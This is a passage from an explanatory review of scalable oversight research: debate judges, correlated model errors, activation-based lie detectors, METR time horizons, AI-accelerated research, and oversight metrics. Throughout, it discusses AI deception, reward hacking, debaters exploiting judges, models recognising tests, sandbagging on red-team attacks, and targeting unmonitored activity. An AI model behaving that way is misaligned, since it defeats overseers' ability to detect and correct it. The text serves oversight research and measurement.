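*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the judge's ability by using the same debaters throughout, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates were about little-known scientific and technical developments such as mirror life, and neither side had privileged information. The table gives the accuracy of six AI judges with no assigned prior belief.

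| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. The stronger judges show no steady trend, but the small Gemma model's accuracy fell to chance, and the two other small open models also lost accuracy. This pattern is the opposite of what scalable oversight requires, because the judges furthest below the debaters in capability need the most help.

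Human judges did better in five experiments by Carro and colleagues, which recruited 507 participants. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while it was close to 50% after consultancy. However, the debate group started unusually low, and with about 90 people, its final score is not clearly better than guessing. Confidence was a useful signal, since 75% of judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right, but only about a quarter of judges were that confident.

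Weak judges may do better when models cooperate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge assesses the consensus they reach. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, this method beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judges but trailed it by about 3% for stronger ones. A second pair of models gave no usable comparison. The method also removes the opponent that might expose a mistake, so it offers little protection if both models are wrong in the same way.

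Most of these experiments used models that had not been trained against their judge. Carro and colleagues describe two exceptions from 2026. Wells and colleagues found that training debaters with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that debate training reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task intends) compared with training on an AI judge's ratings alone.

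### When overseer and system make the same mistakes

An AI overseer is most useful when it is right where the overseen system is wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* measures how far two models' mistakes overlap, after allowing for the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}.$$

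Two models that each answer 90% of two-option questions correctly would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were independent. If they agree on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The full version of $\kappa$ also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* sorted 130 models by accuracy on two benchmarks and compared each one with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models had more overlap in their mistakes. Judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

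To see what this does to oversight, suppose that overseer and overseen system both have error rate $e$ on two-option questions. The overseer then shares a fraction

$$e + \kappa(1-e)$$

of the system's errors, and will approve them. Take a made-up case in which $e$ falls from 20% to 5% while $\kappa$ rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The share of errors that the overseer misses grows from 28% to 43%, so observability falls from 72% to 57%. Undetected errors still become rarer, falling from 5.6% to about 2.2% of all questions, because the system makes fewer mistakes. But as $e$ approaches zero, the missed share approaches $\kappa$, so greater accuracy alone can't bring it any lower.

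Later work has mostly found the same overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found more correlated errors among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared judges of chatbot answers on RewardBench, a benchmark for such judgements. It found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier models from different providers, about the same as between different Gemini models, so switching provider made the errors almost no more independent. The frontier models' errors were more correlated than those of open models, though this was not clearly true of the Gemini group on a second set of comparisons. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge, and these persisted in the more expensive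 versions.

Part of the trend may come from the benchmarks. If 3% of a test's official answers are wrong, two perfect models will both be marked wrong on exactly those questions and appear to share all their errors. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that better models may choose these more often. *Great Models Think Alike* found that harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty is an unlikely explanation, but the paper could not establish what causes the overlap.

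Using different models as overseers helps somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that a frontier model and an open model shared fewer errors than two models from the same group, so a weaker overseer can add evidence that a second strong one would not. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion after the debate raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58% to 64%. Panels of copies of one model gained nothing, and a judge in the minority on those panels was more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one.

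### Lie detectors that grow with the model

A detector that reads a model's internal activity can improve as the model does, without needing a stronger overseer. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Their detector is a simple classifier attached to the middle layer of the network. It flags answers that look deceptive. An expensive reviewer judges those, and a cheap, easily fooled reviewer judges the rest. The model then trains on the resulting preferences. Both reviewers were simulated, and the cheap one preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

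With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, 34% of answers from a trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters were deceptive and undetected, compared with 14% for one with 405 billion. The decline was robust only for detectors that catch at least 80% of lies. A power law through the two end points has an exponent of about −0.15, so a model ten times larger has about 29% less undetected deception. At that rate, reducing the share from 14% to 1% would require a model tens of millions of times larger.

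Some of the improvement came about because the larger overseen models were already less deceptive before reinforcement learning began. This outweighed an opposite trend at lower detection rates, where larger reward models learned the cheap reviewer's preference for undetected lies more accurately. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) had already found that the trained model lies more when the detector misses more lies.

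The detector also needs training examples that resemble the answers it will check. In their online summary, Hollinsworth and colleagues report that a well-matched detector wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest Llama answers while catching 90% of lies. Detectors trained on other datasets flagged between 3.7% and 14% of honest answers. The expensive reviewer would have to read 30 of every 10,000 honest answers with the well-matched detector and up to 1,400 with the others. For Qwen models, the mismatched detectors flagged at least 43% of honest answers, which would remove most of the saving. Rejecting flagged answers without review worked about as well in the main tests, but it also relies on the detector.

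These lies were always identifiable from the conversation, so a monitor that reads the text could have caught them easily. *Did you lie?* found that three of its four detectors did much worse on models trained to deceive. Their median accuracies were between 81% and 85% on prompted lies but between 50% and 65% on the trained models, where guessing would give 50%. The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, reached 82%, partly because the experimenters had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. The trained liars all came from two closely related 27-billion-parameter models, so the experiment doesn't show how detection of trained deception changes with model capability.

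### Slopes, single points and the missing answer key

The lie-detector experiments and the study of shared mistakes provide the clearest trends, though in different directions, because they cover many models and measure size or ability separately from the oversight result. Khan's experiment gives a trend across debaters of different strengths. Carro's gives one across judges, although Carro's judges come from different developers and differ in more than strength. Elasky's five pairings change both sides and the task at the same time. The sandwiching study, Michael's debates and Recchia's experiments each give a single data point, for one kind of human judge. A single data point can show that a protocol works at today's capability gap, but not whether its advantage is growing or shrinking.

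Like performance gap recovered, all these accuracy figures depend on an answer key, and nobody has one for a system more capable than every available judge. Researchers could use questions whose answers become known later, such as questions about future events or the results of physical experiments, but only some claims can be tested this way.

Extrapolation is risky because a judge's accuracy may collapse once the debaters are sufficiently stronger than the judge, instead of declining smoothly. In Carro's experiment, Gemma was right 72% of the time before it read a debate between much stronger models, and its accuracy fell afterward. People still benefited from debates between the same models, with each turn limited to about 100 words. Nobody knows how much stronger the debaters would have to be before people's accuracy fell as Gemma's did.

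## Attempts to measure both rates in AI development

Experiments with judges and critics test oversight at a chosen capability gap. To find out whether oversight keeps up in practice, researchers would need to measure both capability and oversight repeatedly as companies build new models. Several groups publish repeated measurements of capability. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for oversight, only substitutes that each measure part of it.

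### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known capability series. It gives AI agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with time horizon $h$ completes a task of length $t$ with probability

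$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time is $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if $\beta$ is 0.5, it is a sixteenth. The lengths are in human working time, so a horizon of ten hours says nothing about how long the model itself works.

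When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the earlier rate. On METR's newer and harder tasks, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

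The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis without treating the human task times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error, if constant, multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged.

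An error that grows with task length would change the measured doubling time. METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If a task that takes a typical expert $T$ hours takes METR's testers only $T^{0.9}$ hours, long tasks look shorter than they are, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months corresponds to a true one of about 3.2 months.

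Measurement also gets harder as models improve, because METR needs longer tasks and has to time people doing them. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. Two months later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the set. Harder tasks would help, but two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of expert work.

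Using longer tasks also doesn't solve the problem of measuring work that no program can score. METR's November update included some of this work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. METR called newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Oversight is also hardest on these tasks, so capability measurements are least reliable where comparing them with oversight would be most useful.

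Company data suggest much shorter horizons on everyday research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. Both can be true because an agent can complete some long tasks and still fail at many shorter ones.

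Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons OpenAI and Google measured on their own work with METR horizons for the same models, which he estimated from a general capability index. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Naam's figures imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Part of the difference may arise because employees delegate some tasks that are impossible or badly described, which would lower success at every task length.

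Naam's more important claim for a rate condition is that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and the comparison relies on estimated METR horizons. But if the difference persists, the 3.6-month doubling time describes progress on well-specified tasks and overstates progress on the work companies delegate.

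### Acceleration inside AI companies

METR has also tried to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

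The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results:

| Estimate | Recent speed relative to the earlier period |
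|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval excludes the possibility of no speed-up only if the main analysis is the right one. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

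METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue.

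The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the earlier speed. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether progress is just above or just below twice the earlier speed.

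A doubling of capability progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and software quality. Let their growth rates be $g_K$ and $g_M$. If only software speeds up, by a factor $x$, then doubling total growth requires

$$g_K + x\,g_M = 2\,(g_K+g_M), \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = 2 + \frac{g_K}{g_M}.$$

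Software progress must be three times as fast if software and compute originally grew at the same rate, or 2.5 times as fast if software grew twice as fast as compute. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the labour exponent $\lambda$ is 0.5, so making software progress $x$ times as fast takes $x^2$ times the labour. Cotra uses a range of two to three for $x$ to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it, which gives four to nine times the labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

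Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of about 12, but such reports may be too high. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimates were that AI tools made their work three times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable. METR saw reasons to doubt even those numbers. Kwa (2026) started instead from an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day. If the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

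The increase in research labour may matter more to reviewers than the increase in capability growth. If Cotra is right, a company whose models improve twice as fast has about ten times as much research labour, and much of what that labour produces needs checking. An oversight team that doubled its output would match the increase in capability growth but fall far behind the increase in labour.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company credited the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. The company's position may have changed since. In an interview that The News International covered at the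 end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

Both companies could be right about themselves, since they use AI differently and measure progress on different indices. However, an outside team has examined Anthropic's data in depth, while Google DeepMind's October account is self-reported.

### Substitutes for an oversight series

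EleutherAI found in Anthropic's model cards that misbehaviour on a fixed audit halved every four months, an eightfold fall in a year. This is the closest thing to a measured rate for oversight. It shows how fast developers remove problems that an existing test can detect, but not whether they are getting better at finding problems that the test misses.

Re-scoring old models provides some evidence that the tests are improving. The same model cards show that newer audits find more misbehaviour in a given model than older audits did, so the older audits missed some of it. But as long as each new audit finds more problems in the same old model, nobody knows how many remain.

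Another substitute is how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's actions and writing, including its written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) set the aim of finding scaling laws for automated monitors. By February 2026, METR had run early experiments in which detection depended on how strong the monitor was relative to the agent (METR, 2026). A detection rate is therefore informative only if both the monitor and the agent are specified. Testing every new agent with the same old monitor would show how quickly agents become harder to monitor, while using the best monitor available at each date would show whether monitoring keeps up.

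Both series could change abruptly. If developers switched to models that do most of their reasoning without writing it down, a monitor that relies on written reasoning could lose much of its accuracy in one model generation. Researchers could not have predicted that drop from a smooth earlier trend.

A monitor can't detect problems in activity it doesn't cover. In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents had gaps in coverage. That same month, OpenAI stated in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

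If misbehaviour is equally common in monitored and unmonitored activity, observability is coverage multiplied by the detection rate. A monitoring system that covers 90% of activity and catches 60% of the misbehaviour there has an observability of 54%. Extending coverage to all activity would raise that to 60%, and further gains would have to come from better detection. Coverage is relatively easy to count and worth improving, but it can't exceed 100%, so as a measure of oversight it can't keep growing with capability for long. It also overstates protection if misbehaving systems can tell which activity is unmonitored.

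### Scoring every model with every audit

EleutherAI proposes preserving old audits, old models and the settings in which developers used them. Researchers could then apply new audits to old models and old audits to new ones. The table gives made-up figures for the share of tasks on which each audit finds misbehaviour.

| | 2024 audit | 2025 audit | 2026 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 4% | 8% | 16% |
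| 2025 model | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 2026 model | 1% | 2% | 4% |

A company that tested each model only with that year's audit would report 4% three times, as if nothing had changed. The full table shows two changes that cancel out. Each model misbehaves half as often as its predecessor on the same audit, and each audit finds twice as much misbehavior in the same model as the audit before it.

Suppose that model $i$ misbehaves at a true rate $q_i$ and audit $j$ catches a fraction $o_j$ of it, so that the table entry is

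$$M_{ij} = q_i\,o_j.$$

Dividing two entries in the same row cancels $q_i$ and leaves the ratio of the two audits' coverage. Here the 2024 audit caught a quarter of what the 2026 audit catches. Neither audit's absolute coverage is known, because doubling every $q_i$ and halving every $o_j$ would give the same table. If the 2026 audit catches everything, the 2024 audit caught 25% of misbehaviour, and if it catches half, the 2024 audit caught 12.5%. Re-scoring can therefore put an upper limit on past observability if the newer audit applies the same standard and raises few false alarms.

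An estimate of an audit's coverage would be useful for EleutherAI's model of AI systems that help build their monitors, which assumes an observability of 50%. But the estimate would arrive late. Nobody could calculate the coverage of the 2026 audit until better audits existed, and by then developers would have moved on to other models.

The absolute level becomes easier to estimate if new audits eventually stop finding more misbehaviour in old models. EleutherAI would take this as a sign that audits have found nearly all the misbehaviour in those models, as long as the same audits still find new problems in new models. If they don't, audit research may simply have stalled. EleutherAI also concedes that a sufficiently capable deceiver might control which problems are found, and that the levelling off might come too late to help with urgent decisions.

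The table also provides a test of whether a single coverage figure for each audit holds across models. The nine entries depend on only five independent quantities in the formula, which leaves four checks. Suppose the 2026 model scored 1%, 2% and 12% instead of 1%, 2% and 4%. The 2024 audit would then catch only a twelfth of what the 2026 audit finds in the newest model, compared with a quarter in the older ones. Developers might have trained away the behaviour that old audits detect and left the rest, or new models might recognise old audits from their training data.

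The fixed-audit series would not show this, because scores on the 2024 audit would still halve with each generation. Comparing audits of different ages on the newest model is therefore especially informative, and it requires only that developers keep their old tests working.

### The oversight gap

A broader proposal looks at the whole process of AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March, say that people have oversight of a research process to the extent that they understand it and use that understanding to control what it produces. They distinguish three quantities:

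- Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs.
- Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, including expertise, working hours and monitoring tools.
- Oversight achieved is how much understanding and control people actually exercise.

The oversight gap is demand minus oversight achieved. Oversight capacity affects the gap only when people use it, and a company may leave it unused to save money or time. Most of the models in earlier sections assume that available oversight is applied. But Anthropic's testers had the chance to reject every dangerous command and missed most of them.

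Automating AI research can narrow or widen the gap between oversight and capability. AI agents leave detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which would be unacceptable for human employees. Automating routine work also frees researchers to check results, though Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend the time on capabilities instead. However, researchers who no longer write code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Faster research also produces more work to review, and each decision carries higher stakes if the next model is a bigger jump in capability.

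Chan and colleagues track changes in demand but do not set its absolute level, because people disagree about how much to give up for safety. Their framework can therefore show whether the gap is widening, but not how large it is.

The table lists their main indicators for oversight, with the quantity each mostly bears on.

| Indicator | Bears mostly on | Effort for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Demand | Among the easiest |
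| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Demand | Among the easiest |
| How researchers spend their time | Capacity | Among the easiest |
| Incidents in which AI systems subvert control | Demand and oversight achieved | Somewhat more |
| Retrospective studies of how well oversight worked | Oversight achieved | Most |

The indicators that are easiest to measure describe how much companies rely on AI and how many hours people have to check its work, but only the hardest one directly tests whether the checking worked. Chan and colleagues recommend reading the indicators together. For example, they would worry if AI played a larger part in high-stakes decisions while observed defects in its work also rose.

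They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research, which would give direct evidence about Carlsmith's two feedback loops. Staff surveys are one of the simplest ways to do this. But when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. A comparison between teams could still work if everyone overestimates their progress by the same factor. However, safety researchers often get weaker feedback on their results, so they may overestimate by more than capabilities researchers do.

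### Code written by AI and changes steered by people

Published company figures show that these indicators are far from measuring the gap. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

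The figures are compatible, because a person can steer a change in which AI writes every line. They also measure different things. Anthropic's 90% is the share of code written by AI, which measures automation but gives little information about oversight. The figure could be the same whether engineers read every line or none.

The 45-fold increase is more useful because it bears on demand for oversight. Suppose an engineer used to spend six hours a day writing and checking 200 lines, or 108 seconds a line. At 45 times the volume, the same six hours allow 2.4 seconds a line, and the engineer could not review all that code line by line. Demand may have risen less than 45-fold, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and some code matters little if it fails. Automated review may also have added capacity that the figure doesn't include.

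Google DeepMind's 88% seems closer to a measure of oversight achieved, but a person might contribute because the AI got stuck, without checking the rest of its work. A fall to 50% could mean that the AI made fewer mistakes and needed less oversight, which would shrink the oversight gap. It could also mean that people had stopped supervising work that still needed it, which would widen the gap. The remaining 12% is also ambiguous, since someone may review a change after an agent has finished it alone.

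OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports a wider set of indicators, covering the use of agents, their cost relative to human labour, how researchers spend their time, and the amount of code and experiments they produce. Several of these closely match what Chan and colleagues asked for. The indicators help to estimate how much work needs oversight and how many hours people could give it, but they don't count the errors that oversight misses.

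To count those errors, a company would need experts to thoroughly examine a random sample of finished changes. If each examination took two days, as in the earlier example of a hidden vulnerability, a sample of 300 changes would take 600 days of expert work. If the experts found that reviewers had missed serious defects in 2% of the changes, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points either way. That is too wide to detect a rise to 3% in a sample of the same size the next quarter.

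## Whether comparing the two rates is meaningful

Even perfect measurements of capability and oversight might not show which of them grows faster. METR reports time horizons in hours, while a test of a monitor gives the percentage of attacks it catches. Comparing growth in capability and oversight requires choosing a scale for each, and that choice can determine the answer.

### How a change of scale can reverse the result

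Suppose that an AI system's time horizon doubles every year, and that the odds of a monitor catching an attack double too.

| Year | Time horizon | Odds of catching an attack | Catch rate | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 4 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 8 hours | 8 to 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 4 | 16 hours | 16 to 1 | 94% | 6% |

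The time horizon grows sixteenfold in four years, while the catch rate less than doubles. But a catch rate can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow down however good the monitor becomes. Here it gains 17 points in the first year and only 5 in the last. The difference in growth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that capability is far ahead.

Capability can also be measured by the logarithm of the time horizon, counted as doublings above one minute. On this scale, exponential growth is a straight line, and capability rises from 5.9 to 9.9, or by 68%. If oversight is measured by odds, it has grown sixteenfold and seems to be far ahead. The AI system and the monitor are the same in both comparisons.

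The type of scale determines which comparisons make sense. On an ordinal scale, only the order matters, so any change that preserves it is allowed, such as squaring or taking the logarithm of every number when all are positive. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences also mean the same thing, and only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so only the unit is arbitrary. Percentage growth requires a ratio scale, and the subtraction $S - C$ requires a common unit. If people know only that this year's model is more capable than last year's and this year's monitor is better, they can't conclude which improved faster.

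*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) describes measurement as matching a relation between systems, such as "is at least as capable as", to a relation between numbers. The numbers support only the conclusions that the relation between systems justifies. Hours form a ratio scale for time, but a system whose time horizon doubles isn't necessarily twice as capable.

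*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested how well the time a task takes people tracks its difficulty for AI. It reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and estimated each task's difficulty from which systems completed it. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

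The best reply to the scale objection comes from the same analysis. Across all the tasks, the systems' estimated abilities matched the logarithms of their METR time horizons almost perfectly. Each step of a given size on that ability scale multiplies a system's odds of completing any given task by the same factor, so the logarithm of the time horizon behaves roughly like an interval scale. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship must hold for longer tasks, and they note that in video understanding, METR found little correlation between how long tasks take humans and whether AI succeeds at them.

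Education researchers have faced this problem with test scores. In one US survey, the reading gap between Black and white children grew from 0.25 to 0.61 standard deviations between kindergarten and third grade. Bond and Lang (2012), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, found plausible rescalings that kept the children in the same order but reversed the growth of the gap. They suggest three responses: draw only conclusions that hold on every scale, assume a particular distribution of ability, or tie the scores to an outcome that matters.

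Conclusions about levels can hold up better under rescaling than conclusions about growth. Bond and Lang note that it may be useful to know that the third-grade gap is between 0.5 and 0.7 standard deviations, but not that it grew by somewhere between 0 and 0.6. Similarly, it may be clear that a monitor catches enough attacks today even if nobody can compare its rate of improvement with that of AI capability.

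The choice of scale can even affect the apparent shape of a trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data up to late 2025 and found that growth had started to slow in June of that year. The fit minimised the squared error in the time horizons themselves, which gives the longest horizons the most influence. METR had fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons, which gives every doubling equal weight. Later models have not shown the plateau that the S-shaped curve suggested.

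### Several dimensions and the weakest one

Capability and oversight each combine many abilities that improve at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, apparently starting around when reasoning models arrived in 2024. It adds that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

An average catch rate can rise even as detection gets worse in the weakest area. Suppose a monitor's catch rate rises from 90% to 98% for sabotaged code and from 60% to 75% for tampering with training data, but falls from 45% to 30% for misleading research summaries. The average rises from 65% to about 68%, which is an improvement if misbehaviour is accidental and equally common in all three areas. But if a system deliberately chooses the area where it is least likely to be caught, its chance of escaping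 detection rises from 55% to 70%.

Comparison is still possible, but it requires a rule for combining the dimensions. When one open route is enough to cause serious harm, each route needs its own rate condition. When a harmful action has to get past several independent safeguards in turn, their miss rates multiply, so three safeguards that each catch half of all attacks together catch 87.5%. Sienicki and Sienicki draw the same distinction between safeguards that compensate for one another and a critical barrier whose failure no other improvement can offset. Engineers can often work out which rule applies to a particular deployment, but they can't apply it to a route that nobody has thought of.

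### Whether better oversight is just greater capability

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of their general capability. More capable models scored better on many of the benchmarks. They called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". The same confusion can affect a comparison of how fast oversight and capability grow. If a monitor improves only because it runs on a newer model, its rising score may reflect the same capability growth a second time.

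Suppose a monitor gains 100 Elo points against a fixed set of attacks, and the improvement in its underlying model accounts for 90 of them. A funder who wants to know what oversight research achieved should count only the other 10. Someone who relies on the monitor should count all 100, but should also subtract what attackers have gained from newer models. If the attackers have gained 95 points, the monitor's lead has grown by only 5.

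The best reply is therefore to test current monitors against current systems. As in Engels and colleagues' oversight games, oversight can depend on general capability, as long as it gains at least as much from general progress as the system it oversees does. Correlations between safety scores and capability can't replace this test, because they show only how one side improves.

Separating the two causes still matters for forecasts. Hollinsworth and colleagues' lie-detector results improved partly because the larger overseen models were less deceptive to begin with, so the trend could change if that isn't true of a later generation.

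### When the overseen system affects the measurement

Some measurements of oversight depend on how the overseen system behaves during a test. Chan and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour, so tests may underestimate misalignment.

Suppose a system misbehaves at rate $q$ in ordinary use, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $a$ of tests, the measured rate is

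$$q_{\text{measured}} = q(1-a).$$

If the share of misbehaviour that the measurement misses, $a$, rises from 20% to 60%, measured misbehaviour halves even when actual misbehaviour stays the same. A constant $a$ would lower measured misbehaviour without changing its growth rate. But $a$ probably rises with capability, which would make oversight seem to improve fastest when models improve fastest.

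Telling the system to misbehave can reduce this problem. Chan and colleagues propose instructing AI systems to sabotage experiments, insert backdoors or manipulate evaluation results in a copy of a company's research environment. The company then measures the share of attempts that its real oversight systems catch. The result no longer depends on whether a system would misbehave without being asked, and the experimenters know how many attacks took place.

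A system could deliberately attack badly, which would inflate the catch rate. Experimenters can check for this by planting their own flaws, but a capable system might think of flaws that are harder to catch. A high catch rate is therefore weaker evidence that oversight works than a low one is that it fails. If oversight misses half of the attacks from a system that may be holding back, it would probably do no better against one that is trying its hardest.

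### How much evidence it takes to detect acceleration

Even with a well-chosen scale, we still have to distinguish a real change from chance. Li and colleagues studied how soon an ideal observer could tell accelerating AI progress from steady exponential growth. In their model, progress comes in separate improvements that each multiply capability by $1+h$. Under steady growth, improvements arrive at a constant average rate. Under acceleration, each improvement multiplies that rate by $e^{\ell}$, where $\ell = \varepsilon\ln(1+h)$ and $\varepsilon$ is the exponent that governs the explosion in the growth models.

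The observer records the first $n$ waiting times and then decides once. To keep the chance of error at or below $\alpha$ under either hypothesis, the observer needs approximately

$$n^* \approx (12z_\alpha^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}$$

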